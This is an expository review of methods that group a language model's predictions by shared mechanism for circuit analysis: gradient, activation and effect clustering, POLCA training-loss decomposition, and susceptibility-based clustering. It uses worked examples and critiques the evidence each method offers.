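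The loss cutoff makes the linear estimate inaccurate because the loss is nearly flat when the model is almost certain, and the gradient reflects only that flat part. Suppose there is only one serious competitor and the answer's logit is 5 higher, which gives the answer a probability of 99.3%. Removing a component that contributes 4 of those 5 would raise the loss by about 0.31 nats, but the linear estimate is only 0.027. This matters less for clustering, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the vector and, in this simple case, the estimates remain proportional to each component's contribution to the logit difference. But they would be a poor guide to how much the model depends on each component.

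An invented example shows why activations and effects can produce different groups. Take three contexts:

- "The nurse checked the patient's blood", with the answer "pressure".
- "Ward rules: 1. Wash your hands. 2. Wear gloves.", with the answer "3".
- "Cake: 7. Add the eggs. 8. Stir.", with the answer "9".

Suppose the model has just four relevant features. Each cell below gives a feature's activation, followed by its effect in nats.

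| Context | Medical text | Cooking text | Numbered list | Phrase with "blood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 2; 0.01 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0.08 |
| Ward rules | 2; 0.01 | 0; 0 | 1; 0.08 | 0; 0 |
| Cake | 0; 0 | 2; 0.01 | 1; 0.08 | 0; 0 |

The ward rules' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with those of the blood pressure context and 0.2 with those of the cake recipe, so an algorithm would probably group the two medical texts. The similarities between effects are 0.02 and 0.98, so it would group the two lists instead. The topic features are strongly active but barely affect the prediction, so multiplying their activations by the gradient removes most of their contribution to the similarity.

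I chose these numbers to make effects look good, and it isn't hard to spoil the result.

Suppose the model also has late features that each promote one answer, with an effect of 0.16. The similarity between the two lists would then fall to 0.20. The ward rules would have a similarity of 0.80 with "5 − 2 =", where the answer is also "3", even if the two predictions had no other feature in common. Effects depend on the gradient of the loss, so comparing them favors predictions with the same answer token, as comparing parameter gradients does. This bias is stronger when features that promote a single token account for more of the total effect.

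Effects and parameter gradients combine the same two ingredients, activations and error signals, in different ways. For one weight matrix at one position, the similarity of two parameter gradients is the overall similarity of the activations times the overall similarity of the errors. For effects, the dot product between a sample with activations a and gradients g and another with activations b and gradients h is

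Σᵢ (aᵢbᵢ)(gᵢhᵢ)

A component adds to this sum only if it is active and matters in both samples. With SAE features, each term corresponds to something a person may be able to interpret, whereas a single weight usually means very little by itself. This is a good reason to expect effects of sparse features to work best of the five, though the expectation is based on how the vectors are built rather than on measurements.

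### Which token positions to keep

Clustering algorithms need vectors of equal length, but contexts differ in length. For activations and effects, Marks and colleagues tried two solutions, either keeping only the last N positions before the answer token or summing over all positions. Parameter gradients don't require this choice because they have one number per weight, regardless of context length.

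Keeping the last N positions preserves order but discards earlier activations. If a list item is 40 tokens long and N is 10, the previous item's number lies outside the window. The final position may still contain information about it, since attention moves information forward, but the vector no longer shows where that information came from. Comparing exact positions can also separate samples that belong together. "Asked the patient" and "asked the elderly patient" have the verb in different positions, so a feature active on the verb in both contributes nothing to their similarity.

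In later work, Bayat Makou and colleagues scored each position separately on their copying task and found 64–74% of the total attribution at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Keeping only that position would therefore lose 26–36% of the attribution. Their prompts had only five positions, though, and the share could be quite different in a long document.

Summing avoids both the cutoff and the misalignment, but it discards order. In a 500-token context about medicine, a medical feature may be active at hundreds of positions and the feature that determines the next token at only one. Summed activations are likely to emphasize topic even more than activations at the final position do. Summed effects should emphasize topic less than summed activations do, because positions that don't matter for predicting the next token contribute little.

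Summed effects can still cancel. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that cancellation removed 7–13% of the total. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges in two ways, by total absolute effect and by largest effect at any one position, to see how often many small effects outweigh a single large one. The two rankings differed on 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% between different subsets of the data. SAE activations are never negative, so they can't cancel, but many small ones can still add up to more than a single large one.

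### Choosing the number of clusters

Marks and colleagues ran spectral clustering on 8,192 samples for every type of vector except parameter gradients, using the same angular similarity as Michaud and colleagues. That requires about 34 million comparisons. They chose the number of clusters, k, that gave the most clusters containing more than one context, instead of fixing k at 400.

The rule chooses the k that produces the most clusters with more than one sample. There is one such cluster when k is 1 and none when k is 8,192, because every sample is then in its own cluster. The count peaks somewhere in between, and choosing k there avoids a result that consists mostly of single samples.

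But the rule favors splitting. A group of 20 similar list continuations counts once if left whole and ten times if the algorithm divides it into pairs. The rule doesn't check whether the members of a cluster resemble each other or whether two clusters should be merged. It would find a best k even for random vectors. So the chosen k doesn't estimate how many behaviors the model has, and a single behavior could easily span several clusters.

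*Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example of oversplitting in a related setting. Its method takes all the inputs that activate one SAE feature and clusters them by the circuit behind the activation. One feature responded to colors and sometimes materials, mostly in descriptions of clothing. A fine clustering separated white clothing from green or black boxes and bags. But the feature was easier to interpret with all the inputs in one cluster, because they shared circuit features for color and material. Smaller groups can still help a researcher find variants of a mechanism. The right k depends partly on that purpose, so researchers can't choose it just by counting clusters with more than one member.

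### Projecting the gradients

For parameter gradients, Marks and colleagues increased the number of samples to 100,000. A behavior that accounts for one in 10,000 eligible tokens would then contribute about ten samples instead of one. Spectral clustering was no longer practical because it would have to compare about 5 billion pairs of samples, so they used k-means, which compares each sample only with the cluster centers.

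The gradients were still too large. Each sample's gradient has about 19 million numbers, so 100,000 gradients contain 1.9 trillion numbers, or 7.6 terabytes at four bytes each. Marks and colleagues multiplied each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to 30,000 numbers, which brings the total to about 12 gigabytes. Each entry of the matrix is nonzero with probability 32/30,000, and a nonzero entry is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each gradient entry therefore contributes to about 32 of the new numbers, and each new number is the sum of about 20,000 gradient entries with random signs.

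It may seem surprising that random sums preserve anything useful. Let g and h be the gradients of two samples, and let R be the matrix. The dot product after projection is

Σⱼ (Σᵢ Rᵢⱼgᵢ)(Σₖ Rₖⱼhₖ)

Multiplying this out gives terms of the form RᵢⱼRₖⱼgᵢhₖ. When i and k are different weights, the random signs are as likely to disagree as to agree, so these terms average to zero. When i and k are the same weight, the product Rᵢⱼ² is 1 with probability 32/30,000 and otherwise 0. Adding over the 30,000 coordinates gives an average of

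30,000 × (32/30,000) × (g · h) = 32(g · h)

Squared lengths and squared distances also grow by a factor of 32 on average. The factor doesn't affect k-means, which depends only on which center is nearest to each point, and it cancels in cosine similarity.

Any one random matrix gives values slightly different from this average. If the gradients are spread over many weights, the error in a cosine near zero is typically about 1/√30,000, or 0.006. Two gradients with a true cosine of 0.20 would usually have a cosine between about 0.19 and 0.21 after projection. The error can be larger when a few weights dominate, because each weight affects only a few of the new coordinates. The projection is therefore probably not the method's main weakness. It also can't correct the original similarities, so any bias toward shared answer tokens remains.

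Another difference is that k-means uses distances, which depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. All else being equal, a token predicted at 75% has a gradient about 25 times as long as one predicted at 99%. Michaud and colleagues removed this effect by dividing each gradient by its length. Marks and colleagues don't mention doing so for k-means. If they didn't, nearly certain predictions would all lie near zero, and therefore near each other, whatever mechanism produced them.

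### Comparing the vectors

Marks and colleagues published no ranking of the five vectors. They describe many of the clusters as behaviors that people can recognize, such as predicting commas in dates, but they don't report what share of each vector's clusters was coherent. They also don't say which vector produced the two clusters whose circuits they examine most closely, so those examples aren't evidence for any one vector. In the slides for their April 2025 conference talk, they summarize the procedure as clustering SAE activations, again without comparing the vectors.

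The runs with parameter gradients used about 12 times as many samples and a different clustering algorithm, so even a careful reading of all the clusters would not isolate the effect of the vector. A fair test would hold the samples, the algorithm and k fixed, and include sorting by answer token as a baseline.

The conference version keeps the clustering procedure from the 2024 preprint and still applies it to Pythia-70M, though it adds a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, to other experiments. Marks and colleagues' project page links to a public browser of all the clusters and their circuits, but the features in the circuits have no written labels. The *feature-circuits-clusters* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, points to what appears to be the browser's code in Michaud's GitHub account. Others can use the browser to check whether the published examples are typical, but they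 would still face the problem of deciding what a cluster's texts have in common after seeing them.

Later work gives some indirect evidence about larger models. *GradientSpace* (2025) took 500 pairs of sentences and compared the similarity of their input embeddings with the similarity of their gradients in Llama 2-7B. The gradients were for LoRA weights, small matrices trained in place of the full model. The two similarities correlated poorly. This supports the idea that the choice of vector can change the groups a great deal, but it doesn't show which choice follows the model's mechanisms more closely.

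*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested gradient clustering on data with known labels. The researchers took worked solutions written by several teacher models and clustered the solutions by their gradients in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 20 times the size of Pythia-70M. The clusters matched the teachers with an F1 score of 98.7%, where 100% would mean no errors, so gradients can recover some real groups in a model of that size. But this task is probably much easier than separating two ways of predicting the same word, because a teacher's style may reveal its identity and each sample was a whole solution rather than a single token.

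The method of Rai and colleagues is the most similar to the indirect-effect vectors. It clusters the estimated effects of edges in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They apply it to prompts constructed for known tasks, which makes the groups easier to check, but they do not search through ordinary text.

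## Grouping text by how its loss fell during training (2025)

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) track the loss on each token during training and group tokens whose losses fell at similar times. The idea is that if one new ability made all those losses fall, the tokens probably belong together. This method uses the history of training, whereas gradients, activations and indirect effects all describe a model after training has finished.

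The simplest version uses only the loss. A researcher saves checkpoints (copies of the model) during training, measures the loss on each token at every checkpoint, and clusters the resulting curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues call this clustering on the exact loss. It missed most of the skills they were looking for, so they developed a method that first splits each token's loss curve into several curves.

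### How a smooth curve hides sudden gains

The model may learn the skills behind a polygenic token at different times. Suppose there are four skills, each lowers the loss by 0.5 nats, and each drop takes about as long as the gap between one drop and the next. Each drop alone is an S-shaped curve with a clear middle, but the drops overlap, so the token's loss falls in nearly a straight line.

A change to the weights that helps some tokens may hurt others, and its effects on a single token can also cancel. If one part of the change lowers a token's loss by 0.3 nats and another part raises it by 0.3, the loss stays flat although the model has changed a lot. A third problem is that, even when the drops are easy to see, two unrelated skills learned at the same time give their tokens similar loss curves, so the tokens end up in one cluster.

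It is unclear how smooth the loss curves of single tokens usually are. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens in models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed level, dropped over a short interval, and levelled off again. This doesn't quite contradict the case for hidden gains, because they fitted each curve with a single S-shape, which captures the largest drop, and there may be smaller ones too. But Kangaslahti and colleagues' plots for English text show the average exact loss of each cluster, and an average over hundreds of tokens can be smooth even if every token's loss drops abruptly.

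Sharp drops wouldn't make the exact loss much better for clustering, though. When Wang, Yang and colleagues aligned the drops in time, the shapes were very similar. A token's curve therefore contains little information beyond when the loss dropped and by how much, and many unrelated tokens must share any given learning time.

### Splitting the loss by direction

The method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), divides a token's loss among directions in parameter space. Each direction is a way of changing all the weights at once, by fixed relative amounts.

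Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most steeply. At each checkpoint in a series, they compute the Hessian of the average loss on a sample of training data, remove the directions they have already chosen, and add the top eigenvector of what remains. The chosen directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Earlier research had suggested that most of the movement in training takes place within a small subspace spanned by such directions.

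High curvature doesn't always indicate learning, because the weights can bounce between the sides of a steep valley without making progress. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore drop any direction along which the average loss rises over training as a whole.

Now let θₜ be the weights at checkpoint t, x a sample and b one of the directions. The change in loss that POLCA assigns to b between two checkpoints is

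POLCA(x, b; θₜ) = ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + ½λₜ(x, b)⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩²

The angle brackets denote dot products. The first is the slope of the sample's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.05, the estimated change in loss is −0.1 nats. For a sample with a slope of +1, the same movement would give an estimated change of +0.05 nats. Attribution patching uses the same approximation, but for changes in activations.

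The last term corrects for the curvature λₜ(x, b) of the sample's own loss. Calculating this curvature for every sample would take too much compute, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the average loss. They acknowledge that an assumption behind the estimate is probably wrong, but the term makes little difference to their results.

Adding up the changes gives the projected loss:

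L_b(x, θₜ) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ⁻¹ POLCA(x, b; θᵢ)

Each token now has one curve per direction, and each curve starts at zero. If the directions covered the whole parameter space, a token's projected losses would add up to roughly the total change in its exact loss. With 50 directions in a model of about 9 million parameters, the sum could be much smaller than that change, and Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report the difference.

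The method clusters the curves separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters and there is no need to assume that tokens are monogenic. For each direction, it first discards the tokens whose projected loss rises. It then clusters the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and marks the other curves as outliers. HDBSCAN requires a minimum cluster size but not a preset number of clusters.

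### Addition, where the skills are known

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2024) had already tried an early version of POLCA on arithmetic in *Loss in the Crowd*. In the later paper, they trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters for 10,000 steps to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They evaluated it on 1,250 sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 tokens in total. They measured the loss every 20 steps (every 5, according to a table of settings) and added a direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50 directions.

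Each output token has two known labels: its position, from thousands to ones, and whether the model must add a carried 1. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the tens digit receives a carry because 7 + 6 is 13, while the hundreds digit doesn't, because 0 + 2 + 1 is only 3.

Clustering on the exact loss gave two clusters, which largely followed digit position and didn't separate carries. The table shows the purest carry cluster each method found, with its purity (the share of its tokens that receive a carry) and its recall (the share of all carry tokens it contains, excluding outliers). The last column is explained below.

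| Curves that the algorithm clustered | Purity | Recall | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 51.4% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 52.4% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Squared gradient along each direction | 66.4% | 94.7% | 28.4% |
| Loss change assigned to single weights | 79.2% | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 94.8% | 76.7% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |
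| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |

The exact loss does even worse than it seems. If all digits are equally likely, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster that mixed tens and hundreds digits would have a purity of about 47%.

The carry cluster is also good evidence that POLCA can group tokens by something other than the answer, because in the tens and hundreds places a carry barely narrows down which digit is correct. In the thousands place, a carry always makes the answer "1", and Kangaslahti and colleagues left clusters dominated by that case out of this comparison.

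The purity of 97.3% is probably optimistic. Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned the clustering settings for this task and chose Hessian directions after trying several alternatives on it. They also used the known labels, which ordinary text lacks, to pick the best cluster from all 50 directions. The result for random directions suggests that most of the improvement in purity comes from splitting the loss at all, and that the directions needn't correspond to skills.

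Hessian directions do matter for the last column. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough in a curve f as the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

with Δ set to 100 steps. It counts as hidden if its average position in a cluster is later than step 1,000, when the average exact loss has flattened. This definition is quite permissive, because every curve has a maximum of this kind, even one with no sudden drop. Read literally, it also marks where a falling curve levels off, not where the fall begins. The low figure for random directions shows that late breakthroughs aren't automatic, but the count can't tell us how abrupt they are.

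### English text

For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They analyzed 12,600 validation tokens every 200 steps, or at about 70 checkpoints. They also report computing 30 directions 750 steps apart. That would require 22,500 steps, more than the whole training run, so at least one of the reported settings must be wrong.

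They removed four directions because the average projected loss along them rose. Along each of the others, they discarded the tokens whose projected loss rose, on average about 6,656 of the 12,600. They don't give the total number of clusters, but the six directions they illustrate have two or three each, 16 in all.

Clustering on the exact loss produced only two clusters. One contained padding, the filler tokens that extend short documents to a standard length. The other contained later pieces of nouns that the tokenizer splits, such as the end of "Brunei" or "Silesian". Continuing a noun is a fairly simple skill, and the clusters showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

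POLCA found something similar in a cluster of foreign names. Other patterns it found include "of" after a noun phrase, commas after parenthetical phrases, and words in a noun phrase that renames the noun before it. However, three of the 16 illustrated clusters contain repeated line breaks and two contain padding. The line-break clusters come from three different directions, each of which also has clusters of other kinds, so directions and behaviors don't match one to one.

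POLCA has an advantage in this comparison because it clusters once for each of 26 directions, while the exact loss is clustered only once. This gives POLCA many more chances to find a recognizable group. The addition results make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference, but they come from a much simpler task.

Both methods also required at least 300 tokens per cluster, so a behavior had to account for at least 2.4% of the validation tokens to form one. It is therefore unsurprising that most of the patterns are punctuation and basic grammar. Gradient clustering in Pythia averaged 25 samples per cluster, so it could find much rarer behaviors.

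### How far to trust the labels

Kangaslahti and colleagues labeled the English clusters in two stages. A program first tagged each token and the three tokens before it with parts of speech. At each of these four positions, it found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster, and kept the set if it had only one or two tags. The researchers then wrote a more specific label by hand after looking at the most frequent tokens and the ten contexts closest to the medoid, which is the cluster member whose curve is closest overall to the other members' curves.

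Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster that passed the automatic stage. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often random groups of tokens would pass. A cluster can pass at any of four positions, and two common tags, such as noun and proper noun, cover much of Wikipedia.

The handwritten labels are based on the ten contexts closest to each cluster's medoid, which make up at most about 3% of the cluster and are the most likely to look alike. In the cluster for noun phrases that rename another noun, two of the three printed examples are subtitles after a colon ("Tin Woodman of Oz: A Faithful"), so the pattern might have more to do with titles. The paper's text also describes one cluster as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause, but its figure describes the same cluster as "from" and "the". Kangaslahti and colleagues say the labels are hard to verify automatically.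 The labels are best read as guesses about what a typical member has in common with its neighbors.

The automatic stage can also miss good clusters. It detects only patterns in parts of speech over four tokens, so it would probably reject a cluster of text that continues numbered lists with different kinds of items. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that some of the directions they set aside contain interpretable clusters.

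### From learning together to sharing a circuit

POLCA provides evidence for circuit analysis that the other vectors can't. Two samples may look alike in a finished model because they share a topic or an answer. If their losses also fell together along the same direction, the model is more likely to have learned something that helps with both. This evidence still partly depends on the answer token, because the slope in the POLCA formula comes from the same gradient that Michaud and colleagues used. The clusters of "of" and of line breaks could easily reflect this dependence.

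*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the link between training history and mechanism. The researchers gave 91 simple tasks to nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and represented each task by a vector from the model's internals. Tasks with similar vectors tended to improve along similar curves. But clustering by history relies on the weaker, reverse inference, from similar curves to similar internals. *In-Context Algebra* (2025), a study of transformers trained on algebra problems, describes some distinct mechanisms that seem to have developed together, perhaps because they perform similar functions. Directions may help to separate such cases, as they did with carries.

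Part of a circuit can also form without changing the loss. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports features that appear before the task loss begins to fall, and ablation shows that the model later depends on them. POLCA tracks changes in loss, so it would generally detect such a feature only once the model began to use it.

Kangaslahti and colleagues did not look for the circuits behind any of their clusters. They suggest that directions could help locate a mechanism in the weights, but a direction can involve every weight in the model, and it doesn't identify the attention heads or features that matter for a given prediction. Finding a circuit would still require a separate search on the cluster.

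Some of the clusters would also need further filtering before circuit analysis. POLCA has no cutoff for loss, so a cluster may contain tokens that the model still predicts badly. Along most of the directions illustrated, the projected loss changes by only a few tenths of a nat, while the exact loss starts at about 10. One cluster consists of tokens that follow a comma, including "known", "travels" and "boost". The loss on these tokens may have fallen together because the model learned which kinds of words are common after commas. A circuit search would then have no confident prediction to explain.

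The need for checkpoints is harder to get around, because POLCA can't be applied to a model whose developer has released only the final weights. Even public checkpoints may be too far apart, since POLCA's estimates depend on the loss behaving simply between one checkpoint and the next. Liu, Sun and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, while those in the Wikipedia experiment were about 1.6 million tokens apart. Computing Hessian directions for a large model would also take a lot of computation. Random directions would take much less, but in the addition test, using them revealed few of the late breakthroughs that the method was designed to find.

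## Grouping text by how the model responds to reweighted data (2026)

A method from Timaeus, a research organization, needs no checkpoints from earlier in training. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) ask how each component of a trained model would respond if one token in one context counted slightly more in the data. They call this response a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material reacts to a small outside influence. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities for language models. *Towards Spectroscopy* uses them to group tokens that draw similar responses from all the components.

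### From extra weight to a covariance

Let L(w) be the average loss of a model with weights w, and let ℓ(w) be its loss on one sample. If that sample makes up an extra share ε of the data, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)L(w) + εℓ(w) = L(w) + ε[ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Retraining the model for every such change would be hopelessly expensive. Gordon and colleagues instead consider many settings of the weights near the trained ones, w*, and give each a probability proportional to

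exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The most likely settings have a low loss and lie close to w*. The constants nβ and γ control how much each requirement counts.

To describe the state of one component, such as an attention head, they hold all the other weights at their trained values and measure how far the average loss has risen, φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*). The susceptibility is the rate at which the expected value of φ changes as ε grows from zero. Extra weight on a sample makes the settings that suit it more likely, so the rate depends on whether those settings have a high or low φ. Apart from the constant factor nβ, differentiating gives a covariance:

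χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

This uses only the original data, so nobody has to train on the altered version.

Suppose three equally likely settings of one head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2 nats. They raise the loss on token A by 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and leave the loss on token B unchanged. Relative to the average, A's loss rises by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance between these relative changes and the rises in average loss is 0.02, so A's susceptibility is −0.02. For B, the relative changes are 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and the susceptibility is about +0.007. A negative value means that the token depends on the head more than text in general does.

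The result is a bit like an ablation score, but it comes from small changes to the component's weights.

Gordon and colleagues draw the settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text, pulls them back toward w*, and adds random noise. Over many steps, it should visit settings roughly in proportion to their probability. They ran four chains of these steps and took 100 draws from each, 55 steps apart. If the 400 draws were independent, an estimated correlation near zero would have a typical error of about 0.05. Draws from the same chain are rarely fully independent, so the real error is probably larger.

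### The argument from similar reasons

Each sample now has a vector with one susceptibility per component. Gordon and colleagues argue that two samples should have similar vectors if similar patterns in the text explain why their answer tokens follow their contexts. A table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token could hold the true probability that each token comes next. A singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simpler patterns, or modes, each of which pairs a weighting of contexts with a weighting of tokens.

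The paper's toy example has three contexts that end in a period. A capitalized word always follows the first, a line break always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both continuations are equally likely after the third context, one mode treats them alike and the other contrasts them. The third context has zero weight on the contrasting mode because it doesn't help to tell the continuations apart.

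The susceptibility vector of any sample is then a weighted sum:

χ(sample) = Σ s_αβ χ_αβ − χ̄

The weight s_αβ depends only on the text. It is how well the context fits context pattern α, multiplied by how well the answer fits token pattern β. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and χ̄ is the same for every sample. Two samples with similar weights should therefore have similar vectors. A cluster should form where many samples share a strong pattern and the model responds strongly to it.

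The equation is correct but only changes coordinates, so it would hold for any complete set of patterns, whether or not they resembled reasons. It explains the clusters only if each sample depends mainly on a few modes, which Gordon and colleagues can't check on real text because the true probabilities are unknown. The argument is also better at showing that samples with the same reasons end up close together than at showing the converse, because a short vector can't separate every pattern in a language and may place samples with different reasons near each other. Even a shared reason doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same mechanism, because the reasons are properties of the text.

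### Finding groups without choosing their number

The main experiment used Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 samples from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in total. Enron emails and computer-generated math problems therefore each count as much as general web text. They don't mention a loss cutoff or a filter for copying.

Each vector has 32 entries. Gordon and colleagues describe the components as attention heads, but this model has only 24 heads. The other eight entries are probably for its six MLP blocks and the embedding and unembedding matrices. Michaud and colleagues left those two matrices out of their gradients.

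A single direction accounts for 71% of the variance in the vectors, so the components largely respond together. To bring out the differences, Gordon and colleagues put all the components on the same scale and then subtract each vector's own average. They link every sample to its 45 nearest neighbors, with stronger links to closer ones, and look for groups with low conductance:

conductance = weight of links leaving the group / total weight of its members' links

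If the members' links have a total weight of 1,000 and links worth 200 lead outside, the conductance is 0.2. A random group has a conductance of about 1. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a random sample as the seed.
2. Rank the samples around it by how often a random walk visits them, when the walk returns to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step.
3. Cut the ranking at the point where the samples above the cut have the lowest conductance.
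4. If the cut keeps more than 99% of the ranked samples, treat them as part of a large mass with no clear edge and set them all aside. If it keeps fewer than 20, set aside only the seed. Otherwise, record a cluster and set its members aside.
5. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of the samples remain.

This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 members, so about 64% of the samples are in a cluster. A cluster needs only 20 of the 780,000 samples, so the method can find much rarer behaviors than POLCA did in Wikipedia text. However, the steps reject candidates by size and set no upper limit on conductance, so a recorded cluster may still be poorly separated from its surroundings.

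### What the clusters contain

Many clusters separate different uses of the same answer token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. "00" in a time is also separate from "00" in a hexadecimal number. Other clusters combine different answer tokens. One contains the variable names "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" after a multiplication sign, and another contains "However", "Thus" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence.

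These examples show that the method doesn't just sort text by answer token. But the answer tokens in a cluster have an average entropy of 1.23, about the same as two or three equally common tokens (depending on whether the unit is bits or nats), so most clusters probably still have one dominant answer or a handful of them. Some clusters correspond to fixed phrases, such as "States" after "United", which sorting by the last two tokens would also find.

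One cluster contains line breaks in legal text with a limited line length. Michaud and colleagues found the same behavior by clustering gradients. Gordon and colleagues say the two kinds of clustering would be formally related if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, which roughly means that the loss curves upward in every direction around the trained weights. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods used Pythia models and text from the Pile.

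The total of 510 overstates the number of distinct behaviors. Two clusters have identical descriptions, the "d" in legal citations such as "F.2d", and four contain "and" in lists or similar text. One cluster is labeled "Not clear".

Induction is missing from the labels, though closing an HTML tag requires recalling the name of the tag that opened it. Its absence is a little surprising because, in *Structural Inference*, susceptibilities separated induction heads from heads for common token sequences in a model with 3 million parameters. That analysis identified the main directions of variation, and copied tokens may vary along a common direction without forming a dense group.

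### Checking twelve clusters

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the cluster labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them. To test whether clusters have a common theme, the researchers took 30 random samples from each of twelve clusters that they also use as illustrations. They chose some of the twelve at random, some because the last or second-to-last token varied a lot, and the rest as examples of clusters based on meaning or grammar. They don't say who judged the samples.

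By their count, at least 75% of the samples fit the theme in every cluster but one, and more than 90% fit in seven, including all the randomly chosen clusters. The exception was C455, which they had selected for its varied tokens. Its theme was capital letters, often in names. Only 15 samples fit, 12 didn't, and 3 were unclear.

The percentages leave out unclear samples. If those count as failures, only four clusters exceed 90%, and the cluster for "people" and similar nouns falls to 73%. Some themes are also lenient. One cluster's theme was the contents of closing HTML tags "or citations", so at least four citation markers counted as successes, although the cluster's label in the main list mentions only the tags.

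The four clusters that still exceed 90% contain "be" after "to", the parenthesis before a multiple-choice option, the bracket that ends an HTML tag, and the contents of closing tags. For the first three, sorting by the last two tokens would probably do almost as well. Clusters with more varied answers are a better test of the method, and they tended to score lower. For example, the cluster of variable names at the start of math problems scored 77%.

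The check is still more informative than the unscored reading that Michaud and colleagues relied on, because Gordon and colleagues used random cluster members and reported the failures. But in their main text they say the check covered 30 random clusters, and they conclude that most clusters are more than 90% on theme. It covered twelve clusters, only some of them random, so it can't support that conclusion about all 510. A useful control would be to judge groups whose members share an answer token but come from different clusters.

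### Agreement with sparse autoencoders

While Marks and colleagues used SAE features as input to clustering, Gordon and colleagues used them as an outside check on finished clusters. No suitable autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they took features from three middle layers of Pythia-70M. For up to 30 samples per cluster, they recorded whether a feature was unusually active at the answer token compared with the surrounding text. They counted the feature as a match if this was true in at least 80% of the samples.

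They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Most of the matched features passed the same activity test on less than 5% of samples from other clusters. One feature was active on 90% of the "True" and "False" answers in a cluster of math problems and on 0.2% of the comparison samples.

This makes it unlikely that the clusters are just sampling noise. It is weaker evidence of how the model predicts the tokens, because Gordon and colleagues measured the features at the answer token, where the model has already read the answer. A feature that recognizes an opening parenthesis could match a cluster of opening parentheses without helping to predict them. Testing for a shared mechanism would require ablating features that are active before the answer.

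The matches aren't one-to-one either. One feature is listed for five clusters with little in common, including "Let" at the start of a math problem, "usepackage" in LaTeX code and part of an Enron email address. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. A cluster without a match isn't necessarily a failure, since several features may describe it together. The rate would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for samples sorted by answer token.

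### Random noise and larger models

To test whether the elaborate sampling was necessary, Gordon and colleagues replaced it with random noise around the trained weights, which ignores how the loss changes. The same algorithm then found 288 clusters with an average of 567 members, so only about 21% of the samples were in a cluster. Answer tokens were less varied, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. The shape of the loss therefore seems to matter, although more and larger clusters aren't necessarily better.

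They also computed susceptibilities for five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The algorithm found only 241 to 358 clusters in each, mostly of kinds already seen in the smallest model. Gordon and colleagues offer three possible explanations: sampling is harder with more weights, distances become noisier with more components, and larger models respond to more patterns at once. The clusters from Pythia-14M also had conductance well below 1 when measured with the larger models' susceptibilities. This shows that the groups aren't specific to one model, but random groups are a weak comparison, because groups with a shared answer token might also have low conductance in every model.

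The method needs a lot of compute for models of this size. The runs took up to five days, on 16 H200 data-center GPUs for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and 40 for the largest. Pythia-14M therefore took at most 1,920 GPU-hours, while the gradient similarities took a few hours on one older GPU but covered 78 times fewer samples. Each draw requires the loss on every sample, so the 400 draws involve at least 312 million loss values. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes a similar trade-off for a related Timaeus method, which scales better with model size than older alternatives but worse with dataset size.

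### From susceptibilities to circuits

Gordon and colleagues did not follow up any of the 510 clusters with circuit analysis. They took the separation of different uses of a token as a sign of distinct mechanisms, but ran no ablations to confirm it. Baker and colleagues came closer in the earlier work on the 3-million-parameter model, where they connected induction samples with the heads of the known induction circuit.

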